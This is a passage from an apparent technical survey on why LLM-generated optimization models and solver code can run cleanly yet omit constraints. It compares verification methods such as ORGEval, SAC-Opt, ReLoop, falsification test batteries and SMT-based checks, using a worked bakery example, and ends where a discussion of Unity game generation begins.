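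In one episode, the stronger agent, Gemini 3.7 at its high reasoning setting, was also misled by a numerical check. It examined a wave solver that contained a spurious forcing term, which kept pushing on the wave from outside. The agent ran the solver, found that the saved values matched the values it expected within a tolerance, and declared the program valid. The check tested behaviour that the faulty solver had produced, so the agreement was no evidence about the forcing term. Tracking the wave's total energy would have tested for this defect directly, because the total should stay constant when there is no friction or outside force.

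*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) had models write both solver code and tests for it, and graded the tests by whether they accepted a correct program and rejected a chosen set of faulty ones. The models ranked differently at writing code than at writing tests, so the model that writes the best solver may not be the best one to check it.

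## Optimization models that solve cleanly but omit a constraint

Companies use optimization solvers to plan deliveries, staff rosters and stock levels. The user writes the decision problem as a mathematical model, and a solver such as Gurobi searches for the best decision that the model allows. Language models can now write the model and the solver code from an ordinary description of the problem. Like MOOSE, the solver works only on the input it receives, and it will often solve a model that lacks a constraint as easily as a complete one.

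### What the status "optimal" certifies

An optimization model has decision variables, whose values the solver chooses to maximize or minimize a quantity called the objective. The values must also satisfy conditions called constraints. The feasible set contains every choice of values that satisfies all the constraints. A solver reports "infeasible" if this set is empty. It reports "optimal" if it has found a member of the set and established that no other member does better, up to a small numerical tolerance.

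Here is an invented example. A bakery has 40 oven slots, and each loaf or cake takes one. The bakery earns 4.9 per loaf and 5 per cake, and it may bake at most 10 cakes. With b loaves and c cakes, the model is:

```
maximize    4.9 b + 5 c
subject to  b + c <= 40
            c <= 10
            b, c >= 0
```

The best plan is 10 cakes and 30 loaves, which earns 197. If a language model leaves out the line `c <= 10`, the solver returns a plan that fills the oven with 40 cakes and earns 200, again with the status "optimal". That status is correct for the optimization model the solver received, since no plan that satisfies the remaining constraints earns more, but the plan breaks the bakery's limit of 10 cakes.

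Removing a constraint never rules out a solution, so a model that was feasible before stays feasible, and the solver usually reports no error. Some omissions do show up. Without the oven limit, the bakery could bake any number of loaves, and the solver would report that the profit is unbounded. Removing a constraint also never makes the reported profit worse, so a user who chose between the two bakery models by their profit would pick the wrong one. A repair loop may drop constraints too, because deleting enough of them will clear any "infeasible" message.

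Such omissions are common. *OptiMind* (2025) found that optimization models written by GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly left out capacity limits and linking constraints, such as a rule that only an open warehouse can ship goods. *COOPA* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of the ORLM system, in which about 95% of the generated code passed but 56.3% of the sampled modelling errors came from incomplete models.

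### Comparing optimal values

Benchmarks usually look for such errors by comparing the solver's answer with a reference answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, call this measure execution accuracy. A program C, run on data θ, counts as correct if

z(C, θ) = z*,

where z(C, θ) is the optimal value that the program returns and z* is the optimal value of a correct model. This is a much stronger check than solver status, because z* depends on what the user asked for. In the bakery example it works: 200 is not 197, so the incomplete model fails.

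But suppose the two profits swap, so that a loaf earns 5 and a cake 4.9, and the bakery must bake at least 5 cakes for a regular customer. Loaves are now the better product, so the solver returns a plan with as few cakes as possible.

| Data | Complete model | Model without the 10-cake limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loaf 4.9, cake 5 | 30 loaves, 10 cakes: 197 | 40 cakes: 200 |
| Loaf 5, cake 4.9, at least 5 cakes | 35 loaves, 5 cakes: 199.5 | 35 loaves, 5 cakes: 199.5 |

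With the second set of data, both models return 199.5, so both count as correct under execution accuracy. If the profits later swap back, the incomplete model will again produce a plan with 40 cakes. In general, the two values agree whenever at least one of the best plans for the incomplete model satisfies the missing constraint.

Wang and colleagues' main objection is that execution accuracy tests an optimization model on a single data configuration, while companies often write a model once and run it on new data many times. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a similar problem. A language model's answer matched the optimal value exactly even though its formulation had only half of the required constraints.

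Comparing solver results also can't expose a wrong model when both it and the correct model are infeasible. Wang and colleagues describe a car factory that must build at least 20 sedans but has only enough labour for 10, so the correct model is infeasible. A wrong model that requires at least 5 sedans and 7 SUVs is infeasible too, because it needs 19 units of labour. In some other problems, the task is only to determine whether a workable plan exists. The objective is a constant, so every model that has a solution returns the same objective value.

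Infeasibility limits how much testing on more data can help. When Wang and colleagues tried five random data configurations per model, infeasibility prevented a solver-based comparison for more than 60% of the models. Among the remaining pairs of generated and reference models, 5.89% got inconsistent verdicts across the five configurations. If a benchmark used only one configuration, its verdict on those pairs would depend on which one it used.

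Execution accuracy also depends on the reference answer being right. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) had 11 experts check seven benchmarks. They found errors in at least 8% of the problems in the best benchmark and at least 54% in the worst, IndustryOR. The errors included wrong reference answers, contradictory descriptions and missing parameters. When generated code gives a different answer from the reference, the cause may therefore be an error in the benchmark.

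### Comparing the models as graphs

Wang and colleagues propose ORGEval, which compares the models rather than their answers. It handles linear programs, whose objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables, and mixed-integer linear programs, which also require some variables to be whole numbers.

The method turns each model into a graph with one node per variable and one per constraint. A variable's node records its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number. A constraint's node records its comparison sign and the number on its right-hand side. An edge joins each variable to each constraint in which it appears, and carries the variable's coefficient there. With the second set of bakery data, the complete model gives this graph (leaving aside the requirement that b and c are not negative):

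| Constraint node | Edge to loaves (profit 5) | Edge to cakes (profit 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Oven slots, ≤ 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Most cakes, ≤ 10 | none | 1 |
| Fewest cakes, ≥ 5 | none | 1 |

The incomplete model lacks the middle row, so its graph has four nodes instead of five. No renaming or reordering can make that graph match the complete model's, so ORGEval rejects the incomplete model even though both models return 199.5.

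Matching large graphs is harder. ORGEval uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which colours each node by its label and then repeatedly updates the colour using those of its neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colours, the models differ. However, the test can give the same colours to different graphs if they are highly symmetric. Wang and colleagues prove that it is reliable for a class of graphs they call symmetric decomposable. In these graphs, nodes that share a colour belong to separate groups, which have the same set of colours and no edges between them. All the reference models in their benchmark, Bench4Opt, are in this class.

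The comparison is fast because ORGEval doesn't have to solve anything. It took 32 seconds on average on 25 unsolved problems from a public library. It also gave the same verdict across all five random data configurations for every model. The proof is a better reason to trust the verdicts than this consistency, since a method that rejected everything would be just as consistent.

The proof covers a strict kind of equivalence that allows only renaming and reordering. If a language model wrote the oven limit as 2b + 2c ≤ 80, the feasible set would be the same but the graph would not match. Good modellers also make larger changes. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes two sound models of a department relocation problem, one with 5,472 yes-or-no variables and the other with 288. ORGEval would treat them as different.

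The two best language models on Bench4Opt, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, each scored 54.8%, and only 2.3% of their outputs failed to compile. About 43% of the outputs therefore compiled but did not match the reference. Some of those may be valid reformulations, so this figure probably overestimates silent failures.

ORGEval also needs a reference model, which limits it to benchmarks and similar settings, because a company that already had a correct model would have no reason to ask for another. Other methods try to work without a reference model. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes the data and checks whether the answer changes, while *SAC-Opt* (2025) reconstructs the problem's intent and compares it with the request.

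### Why the measured gap varies so much

Estimates of how often an optimization model that solves successfully is wrong range from a few percent to nearly all cases. The highest come from RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 inventory-planning tasks by Lian and colleagues. In the basic scenario, a retailer orders three products for five distribution centres over 20 periods, with interacting limits on shelf life, storage and supply. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a feasible solution for 91.1% of the tasks and a correct one for 0.5% (one task). Claude Opus 4.6 returned feasible solutions less often but correct ones far more often, so ranking the two LLMs by solver status would have put the less accurate one first.

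The lowest estimate comes from the study by Li and colleagues, which is mainly about how efficiently the generated optimization models solve. They ran 11 language models on EfficientOpt, a set of 561 expert-reviewed tasks. Of the 6,171 resulting programs, 4,602 reported "optimal", and 338 of those had the wrong objective value.

The table compares these results with those on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of shorter problems that Lian and colleagues also used. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

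| Tasks | Language model | Passed the solver check | Passed and matched the reference value | Wrong share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| RetailOpt-190 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 69% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% | 36% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% | 25% |
| EfficientOpt | 11 models combined | 74.6% | 69.1% | 7% |

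The tasks seem to explain most of the variation. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in both studies, with an overall accuracy of 22.6% on RetailOpt-190 and 78.8% on EfficientOpt. Lian and colleagues designed their tasks so that many constraints would matter at once, which gives a language model more chances to make a mistake that changes the answer. Results also vary a lot within EfficientOpt, where the 11 models averaged 93.9% on tasks that split into independent parts but 27.3% on five tasks designed for a technique that adds variables during the solve.

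The choice of language model also matters, but weak models do not always fail silently. Three smaller models with about 32 billion parameters failed visibly, returning a feasible solution for at most 2.6% of the RetailOpt-190 tasks.

Differences in how the studies define correctness probably explain less. Both compare objective values, but Li and colleagues require agreement to about one part in a million, while Lian and colleagues require one part in ten thousand for most RetailOpt-190 tasks. The study with the stricter test still found fewer wrong answers. For the other 20 tasks, which have features such as minimum orders and fixed pack sizes, the ReLoop paper gives a tolerance of 1% in one place and 10% in another. At 10%, the bakery's wrong answer of 200 would pass as a match for 197.

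In their solver checks, Lian and colleagues accept a feasible solution, while Li and colleagues require the status "optimal", which is harder to reach.

Some of the RetailOpt-190 gap may come from the benchmark itself. The prompts deliberately leave out boundary conditions, including the condition that the retailer starts with no old stock. A program that omits this condition can give the retailer free stock and bring the total cost close to zero. An expert would probably infer the condition, but omitting it is less clearly a failure of semantic fidelity when the prompt never stated it.

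The prompt and the reference also seem to differ. A sample prompt requires each product's order to be divided among the distribution centres in fixed shares, while the published reference formulation lets each centre order separately. If the reference answers follow the published formulation, a program that followed the prompt could be marked wrong, at least where storage is very uneven. The paper does not report how many failures have either cause, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence about how often DeepSeek would get a clearly specified inventory problem wrong.

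The 7% from EfficientOpt is, if anything, too low. It includes only wrong values, so a program that omits a constraint without changing the optimum counts as correct.

### What solver error messages can reach

Feeding error messages back to the language model can prompt a correction only if something has visibly gone wrong. Peran and colleagues write that this addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. They credit the figure to the survey by Xiao and colleagues, but the survey gives error rates for benchmarks and has no such breakdown of failures, so it is better not to rely on the figure.

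The results above give a rough upper limit on the share of failures that error messages could help repair, since a repaired program may run and still encode the wrong problem, as with the MOOSE files. On RetailOpt-190, programs that returned no feasible solution made up about 9% of DeepSeek's failures and 36% of Claude's. On EfficientOpt, 1,569 of the 1,907 failed programs (82%) never reported "optimal". The limit therefore depends heavily on the tasks and the language model.

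*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to run its solver code, read the output and revise. The model has up to eight turns and is not told whether its answer matches the reference. The trained model matched the reference value substantially more often than a base model of the same size, and the paper highlights fewer execution errors and fewer answers in the wrong format. Solver feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because the training may also have taught the model to write better initial formulations.

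PEARL's training reward is a form of execution accuracy. A program earns 1 point if its objective value is within 0.001 of the reference, plus up to 0.3 for following the required format. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that matching the objective value is a proxy and does not prove that the model is correct. On the second set of bakery data, a program without the cake limit would earn the full reward, and training would make such programs more likely.

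Recent language models still make many errors that a solver would not flag. *OR-License* (2026) classified the errors of 11 models on complete planning projects, and implementation was the largest category for only two of them. For Claude Opus 5, 42.7% of the errors concerned constraints. Results were more mixed on the large-scale problems in *FrontierOR* (2026), where constraint errors were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%), but implementation errors were the largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 (34.6% and 32.0%). These percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so they don't show whether newer models omit constraints less often.

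## Checking an optimization model without a reference answer

A company that asks a language model for a new staffing or delivery model usually has no reference answer to check it against, only the request, the generated code and a solver that can rerun the code on any data. Researchers have proposed several ways to find missing or altered constraints using only these. The bakery from the previous section can serve as a test case. It has 40 oven slots and may bake at most 10 cakes, but the faulty model leaves out the cake limit.

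### Reconstructing constraints from the code

*SAC-Opt* applies semantic reconstruction to optimization models, with a language model in place of the fixed table used for MOOSE files. The system works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the parameters, variables, constraints and objective from the request. The constraints and the objective, written as short sentences, form the contract.
2. Fixed templates produce the code for parameters and variables. The language model writes a separate piece of code for each constraint and for the objective.
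3. The language model describes in words what each piece of code does.
4. An LLM judge compares each description with the original sentence and answers yes or no.
5. After a "no", the language model rewrites only that piece of code, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to five rounds.

Only then does the system run the program and use error messages to fix crashes.

In the bakery example, the sentence "at most 10 cakes" would have its own piece of code. If that code set a minimum instead of a maximum, its description should read "at least 10 cakes" and the comparison should fail. Because this check does not depend on the profits, it can find an error that does not change today's best plan, which comparing optimal values cannot.

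With GPT-4o, the system was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the next best method on each of seven benchmarks. The largest gain was 21.9 points, on ComplexLP (from 57.7% to 79.6%). The correction loop accounts for only part of that gain, since the system scored 63.8% on ComplexLP without it. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, removing the loop lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and removing the repair of crashes lowered it by 3.5. Errors that the solver does not report therefore seem to matter more on these problems than errors that it does.

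The main risk is a mistake shared across steps, because the same language model carries out all of them. If it misreads a requirement in step 1, it writes code for the misread version, and its description of that code will match the misreading. If step 1 omits the cake limit, no later step checks for it. A manual check of three harder benchmarks found extraction errors in 8 of 171 problems, mostly in parameters or variables. This rate is low, but the problem descriptions average only about 500 to 660 characters, and a real planning brief can run to many pages.

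The reconstruction is also not fully independent of the original text. The prompt for step 3 contains the whole problem description and the original sentence, as an example of the right length and structure. It includes an instruction to rely strictly on the code, but a model that has just read "at most 10 cakes" may still describe faulty code as limiting the cakes to 10. The paper does not measure how often this happens and includes no human check of the judge's individual verdicts. Hiding the original sentence during reconstruction would be an easy way to reduce the risk.

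Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, replace the general-purpose judge with a small model trained on pairs of programs that both run, one right and one wrong. Its scores guide a search that can go back and change the modelling strategy as well as individual equations. In a preliminary test, asking a language model to reflect on its own output fixed 66.7% of the errors that the solver exposed but only 21.4% of the silent ones.

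The paper's headline gain of 7.6 points on three hard benchmarks is measured by counting a problem as solved if any of the sampled programs is correct, which a user without a reference answer could not know. For the program that the trained judge selects, the average gain over the strongest competing method is 3.7 points. The judge's training data has the same weakness as PEARL's reward, because a sampled program counts as right if its optimal value matches the reference. Zhou and colleagues also reran *SAC-Opt* with a smaller language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and found 74.8% accuracy on ComplexLP against 41.4% for plain prompting, which gives some independent support to *SAC-Opt*'s large gain on that benchmark.

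A language model may judge a program better when it is asked concrete questions. In *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), the solver finds one plan that satisfies each constraint in a candidate program with room to spare, one that just meets it and one that violates it. The language model then decides from the request alone whether each plan is acceptable. In other queries, it has to work out some or all of the values in the program's best plan, which are hidden from it.

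An LLM's agreement with the solver on every query is useful evidence that a program is correct, but most correct programs do not pass this test. With GPT-4o, 91.5% of the programs that passed were correct, averaged over four benchmarks, and 34.2% of the correct programs passed. With the reasoning model R1, the figures were 78.5% and 23.0%.

Abdul Rahman and colleagues point out that their queries do not cover requirements that the program leaves out entirely. In the bakery example, detecting the missing cake limit would probably depend on the prices. If cakes earn more than loaves, the faulty program's plans contain close to 40 cakes, and the language model should detect that the request allows only 10. If loaves earn more and the bakery must bake at least 5 cakes, most of the plans contain about 5 cakes, and the missing limit could easily go undetected.

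### Changing a number and solving again

ReLoop, the system that Lian and colleagues built, gives the solver a larger role. A language model lists the constraints in the request and the parameter that governs each one. ReLoop then changes that parameter sharply, multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the model again. It computes

r = |z′ − z| / |z|,

where z is the original optimal value and z′ is the new one. If r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and asks the language model to repair the code. Between 5% and 30%, it records the result and takes no action. If r is above 30%, or the changed model is infeasible, the constraint counts as present. A similar test changes costs and revenues to check that the objective includes them.

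Cutting a limit almost to zero should change a model's result if the limit is in the model, but the change can be small. When a loaf earns 4.9 and a cake 5, the correct bakery model earns 197. Cutting the cake limit from 10 to 0.01 replaces nearly all the cakes with loaves and lowers earnings to about 196. Because this change is only 0.5%, ReLoop flags the correct model. It also flags the faulty model, which earns 200 before and after the cut, so the test does not distinguish between them.

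ReLoop raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, on the retail benchmark RetailOpt-190. The perturbation tests contributed nothing to this rise. Lian and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Configuration | RetailOpt-190: runs | RetailOpt-190: correct | MAMO-ComplexLP: correct |
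|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 72.1% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| With structured prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 73.9% |
| With execution repair | 99.5% | 31.1% | 75.4% |
| With perturbation tests | 100.0% | 31.1% | 79.8% |

On the retail tasks, the whole gain came from the structured prompt, which asks the language model to interpret the problem, write out the mathematics, write the code and check it for completeness. The perturbation tests did help on MAMO-ComplexLP, where they led to 11 corrected programs and 2 broken ones. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. Optimization models for the shorter MAMO problems tend to be wrong in one place, such as a missing constraint. On the retail tasks, the whole structure is often wrong, and the results of such an optimization model can still change plausibly when a parameter changes.

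The table also shows a side effect on the retail tasks, where the share of programs that ran but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 68.9% because many programs that used to fail visibly now ran and gave a wrong answer. On MAMO-ComplexLP, where the perturbation tests worked, that share fell from 23.7% to 18.2%.

ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, to keep a bad repair from spoiling a good program, but this safeguard may also undo correct repairs. Restoring the cake limit moves the bakery's profit from 200 to 197, a change of 1.5%, so ReLoop would keep that repair. If a cake earned 6, the same repair would move the profit from 240 to 207, a change of about 14%. ReLoop, as described, would undo it, even though omitting the limit overstates the profit by more in this case.

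### Tests that every faithful model must pass

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) replaces the threshold with results from optimization theory. The method starts from each number's role in the request: a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, a share of a total, or a rate such as the oven slots per cake. The role limits how the optimal value can respond when the number changes. For example, increasing oven capacity can never reduce the bakery's maximum profit, because every plan that was possible before is still possible.

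A test is sound if every faithful model passes it. Failing a sound test proves that the model is not faithful to the stated roles, while passing proves nothing. Li and Hai prove the soundness of a whole set of tests, which they call a battery. The main ones are:

| Test | Change | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise a capacity | The result does not get worse |
| Curvature | Raise a capacity in equal steps, allowing fractional quantities | Each step helps no more than the one before |
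| Prohibitive limit | Make a product use an enormous amount of a resource | The result is the same as with that product banned |
| Annihilation | Set every requirement to zero in a problem that only has costs | The cost is zero |
| Exchange | Swap all the data of two interchangeable products | The result does not change |
| Crush | Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement very high, where this makes the true problem impossible | The model is infeasible |

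The crush test is the sound counterpart of ReLoop's test. A solver first confirms, using a declared formulation of the problem, that the change makes the problem infeasible. Suppose the bakery must bake at least 5 cakes. A cake limit of zero contradicts that minimum, so the correct model must be infeasible. If a model still returns a plan, it does not contain the limit. The test uses no threshold, and its verdict is certain.

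| | Cake earns more, no minimum | Loaf earns more, at least 5 cakes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoop, correct model | Flags it (profit moves 0.5%) | Passes it (infeasible) |
| ReLoop, model without the limit | Flags it (profit unchanged) | Flags it (profit unchanged) |
| Crush test, correct model | Does not apply | Passes it (infeasible) |
| Crush test, model without the limit | Does not apply | Flags it (still feasible) |

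Without the minimum, the bakery can bake only loaves, so a cake limit of zero causes no contradiction and the crush test cannot be used. It doesn't find the omission, but it avoids a false alarm, which is its advantage over ReLoop's test. When there is a minimum, both tests give the right verdicts.

The threshold test often flags correct models. Li and Hai ran their battery and their own version of ReLoop's threshold test on 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a benchmark of short word problems. The battery flagged none of them, while the threshold test flagged 54.9%, usually because some resource was plentiful and cutting it made little difference. Li and Hai also prove that adjusting the threshold cannot solve this. For any threshold above zero, there are correct models that the test always flags, and at zero it flags nothing.

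False flags can lower accuracy when a system discards the flagged candidates. On one benchmark, a majority vote among eight candidate models gave the right answer for 43.6% of problems. First discarding the candidates that failed the threshold test lowered this to 29.8%. ReLoop never discards a program that solves successfully, so its false flags mainly lead to unnecessary repair attempts.

Li and Hai tested the battery by planting single errors in the 326 models. It detected 56.1% of the errors in five core categories. The table gives the results for each category with and without a declared formulation.

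| Planted error | Battery, with declared formulation | Battery, without it | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum turned into minimum, or the reverse, in a constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximizing in place of minimizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |

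The threshold test has high detection rates partly because it would flag more than half of these models even if they contained no error.

### Where the sound tests are blind

The 56.1% figure depends on a complete formulation of the true problem, which Li and Hai took from the benchmark's annotations. A company would not normally have one, just as it would not normally have ORGEval's reference model. Without it, the battery can use only the candidate model and the roles that a language model extracts from the request. The published rates then imply that it finds about 29% of the core errors. A third of those are cases where the candidate maximizes when it should minimize, or the reverse, which a simple comparison with the request reveals.

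Detection of omitted constraints suffers most when there is no declared formulation. With one, the crush test could be used on 270 of the 846 models from which a constraint had been deleted, and the battery caught all 270. Without one, the battery caught none of the 846. A deleted constraint leaves no trace in the candidate, so the remaining model is internally consistent.

The pipeline around the battery partly makes up for this. It requires the language model to write the optimization model in a format where every number refers to an entry in a list extracted from the request, and it rejects any model that leaves a listed quantity unused. If the list includes the limit of 10 cakes, the pipeline would reject the faulty bakery model before running the tests. This check is much simpler than the battery and may be more useful against omissions. It cannot help with constraints that contain no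 number, such as the rule that only an open warehouse can ship goods. In a worked example about choosing depots, errors in a rule of this kind went unnoticed.

Li and Hai also prove that some errors escape the battery in principle:

- If the model multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant, for example by counting profit in cents, every test still passes. The best plan is unaffected, so this does little harm.
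- If an extra constraint makes no difference on any of the data that the tests try, the battery cannot detect it. It could still rule out good plans on other data.
- If the model misreads the unit of one number, every test that changes only that number passes. Reading the limit as 10 dozen cakes is an example, because zero dozen is still zero and a higher limit still never hurts. The exchange test can expose such an error when two products are interchangeable, and nearly all of the 38.8% of planted unit errors that the battery found came from that test.

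The 0.0% false-flag rate mostly confirms that the software implements the theorem correctly, because the correct models and the roles came from the same annotations. When a language model extracted the roles instead, the strict battery flagged 155 of 562 NL4OPT candidates whose optimal value was correct. Li and Hai examined all 155, first with a language model and then with human review for part of them. About 23% were defective despite their correct optimal value, and the other 77% were false alarms caused by extraction, such as a rate that the language model had labelled as a requirement. These false alarms do not formally contradict the theorem, since each model did conflict with its extracted role, but the user still receives them.

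A less strict version skips a test when the candidate uses a number in a way that contradicts the role extracted for it. This cut the 155 flags to 13, but the battery then caught 15.9% of wrong models, down from 27.6%.

An LLM judge catches more errors than the battery but also flags some correct models. On a panel of 132 planted errors and 60 correct models, five votes from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct models, while the battery caught 47.7% of the errors and flagged no correct models. Most of the judge's false flags concerned models that allowed fractional quantities where the annotations did not forbid them, and some of these flags may have been justified. The two approaches work well together, since a user could act immediately on the battery's flags, which each identify the number and the violated property, and treat the judge's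 flags as reasons to look more closely.

### Comparing the written model with the program

Many systems ask a language model for both an optimization model in mathematical notation and the solver code that implements it. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to determine whether the two agree. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and can also prove that none exist.

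ORSMT checks whether the written model allows any plan that the program forbids, and then checks the reverse. If neither kind of plan exists, the two have the same feasible set. Another query looks for two plans that the objectives rank differently. In the bakery example, if the written model includes the cake limit and the program does not, the solver could return 11 cakes and 29 loaves as a plan that only the program allows. Neither the profits nor the way the constraints are written affects this result, so a program with the rescaled oven limit 2b + 2c ≤ 80 would pass, although ORGEval would reject it.

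One of the paper's worked examples concerns the production of boats (b), planes (p), trains (r) and trucks (t) from limited wood and steel. The written model and the program share these parts:

```
maximize    8 b + 10 p + 7 r + 5 t
subject to  15 b + 20 p + 10 r + 12 t <= 890    (wood)
             5 b +  3 p +  4 r +  6 t <= 500    (steel)
            t <= r
            b <= r
            b, p, r, t whole numbers >= 0
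```

The written model adds the constraint p ≥ b, so there must be at least as many planes as boats. The program reverses it to b ≥ p. Both versions have the same best plan, 89 trains and nothing else, which earns 623. The benchmark's reference answer is also 623, so comparing optimal values doesn't reveal the error. ReLoop passed the program with full confidence. Its perturbation tests were unlikely to catch the error, because the reversed constraint compares two quantities and contains no parameter to change.

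The SMT solver finds the error immediately. Making only one plane satisfies the written model but violates the program's constraints, while making one boat and one train does the reverse. The difference could matter if prices changed. For example, if the profit per plane rose from 10 to 20, the best plan would earn 887 under the written model and 687 under the program.

ORSMT can repair the mismatch by regenerating the program from the written model or the written model from the program. Either repair makes the two agree, but comparing the program with the written model cannot show which direction the request specified.

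Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,034 problems with six sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, which gave 18,204 outputs. ORSMT proved that the written model and the program agreed in 7,867 of them and disagreed in 1,905. In most of the others, one of the two was missing or unusable. The check is fast on small optimization models. With a ten-second limit, it settled 94.6% of the problems, but only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. It covers linear models and compares them on one set of data, so it would not detect a hard-coded value that should change with the input.

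The same logic solver can measure how often an incorrect model still returns the correct optimal value. When Zhang and colleagues deleted constraints from models and kept the cases where the deletion provably changed the problem, comparing optimal values missed 53.5% of the changes. In Li and Hai's experiment, 42% of the models with a deleted constraint still returned the correct value. Checking against a reference answer would therefore miss roughly half of such omissions, at least on benchmark problems like these.

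ReLoop flagged only 9.5% of the disagreeing pairs, along with 0.4% of the agreeing ones. The 0.4% seems to contradict the 54.9% that Li and Hai report for their version of the threshold test, but the figures probably differ because the two experiments ran different parts of the system. Zhang and colleagues label their comparison "ReLoop execution", which suggests that it relied mainly on whether the program ran, while Li and Hai isolated the threshold test. Opt-Verifier, which uses language models to judge the structure, flagged 86.9% of the disagreeing pairs but also 58.2% of the agreeing ones.

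With repair and selection, ORSMT raised the share of outputs in which the written model and the program agree from 43.2% to 88.2%. Before any revision by a language model, it had already roughly doubled the number of agreeing pairs by generating the missing half of a pair from the half that existed. A program compiled from a written model will naturally agree with it, so the increase in agreement is less impressive than it looks. The share of outputs with a correct answer rose from 27.1% to 40.2%. In nearly half of all outputs, then, the written model and the program agreed but did not give the correct answer.

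In another of the paper's examples, a travel company must choose how many of each of four tour packages to offer at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. Both the written model and the program left out the quality requirements, so the cheapest plan was to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. The model and program also differed in one capacity limit. ORSMT could repair that difference, but the best plan was still to offer nothing. The solver returned a sensible plan only after the quality requirements were back in the model, with 34 packages of one type and 43 of another at a cost of 16,300.

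ORSMT needs the requirements themselves in logical form to catch a shared omission. It can then check whether the model allows a plan that violates one of them. In an audit of 654 pairs, this check proved that 293 satisfied every translated requirement and left 232 undecided. A requirement can also be lost during the translation into logical form.

ORSMT can also have a language model review the optimization model against the request, with the computed best plan as evidence. When prompted for one overall judgment, the language model flagged only 11 of 576 optimization models with wrong answers. When prompted to go through every constraint, variable and objective term and quote the sentence each one implements, it flagged 410 of the 576, along with 373 of 876 models with correct answers. ORSMT adopted 231 of the resulting revisions, and the number of correct answers among them rose from 134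 to 174.

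## Game scenes, cloud infrastructure and music programs that load without the requested content

Solving an optimization model produces a plan and a number that a checker can compare directly. Game scenes, cloud configurations and pieces of music are harder to check because they consist of many separate parts, and the software that loads them usually accepts whatever parts are there. Researchers therefore compare the parts with a list of what should be present, and the results depend heavily on where that list comes from.

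### How Mage scores a generated game

In *Mage*, Liu and Tatar (2026) asked four open-weight models to write 26 small games for Unity, a game engine. Each game illustrates one kind of goal from the game-design literature. In "Ownership", for example, the player steers a blue box into eight white boxes and wins once all eight have turned blue. The model had to write a single C# file that builds the whole scene when the game starts.

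The models received one of three types of prompt. The plain-language prompt gave an overview of the goal pattern, examples and related patterns. The other two contained a structured description that a program had extracted from a finished reference game. The behaviour-only version covered the scripts and their settings, and the full-scene version added every object in the scene. One model was left out of the full-scene condition because the prompts were too long for it. Three attempts at each remaining combination gave 858 attempts in total.

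Mage has four measures:

- Compile success means that Unity reports no compiler errors.
- Runtime success means that the code that builds the scene finishes and Unity exits cleanly.
- Structural fidelity compares the scene with the reference game by script names, object names, component types and tags (labels that scripts use to find objects). It covers only games that ran.
- Mechanism adherence compares the chain of events that leads to winning or losing. A program reads this chain from the source code, so code that does not compile also gets a score.

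The last two measures use the F1 score, which compares two lists:

F1 = 2m / (g + r)

Here g is the number of items in the generated game, r is the number in the reference game, and m is the number that match. If the reference has two winning steps and the generated game has three, one of which matches, F1 is 2/5. Missing items and extra items both lower the score.

The table shows how many of 78 attempts ran in each condition, and the F1 score for the steps that lead to a win.

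| Model | Ran: plain | Ran: behaviour-only | Ran: full-scene | F1: plain | F1: behaviour-only | F1: full-scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 63 | 29 | 33 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31 | 3 | – | 0.12 | 0.87 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 14 | 13 | 17 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

On average, 43% of the plain-language attempts ran, compared with 14% of those using the behaviour-only description. The mechanism score was about 0.12 with plain language and between 0.82 and 1.00 with the behaviour-only description. Liu and Tatar conclude that the plain-language games are "structurally vacuous" and that compiling is negatively correlated with functional correctness in this setting.

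### Why the mechanism score cannot support that conclusion

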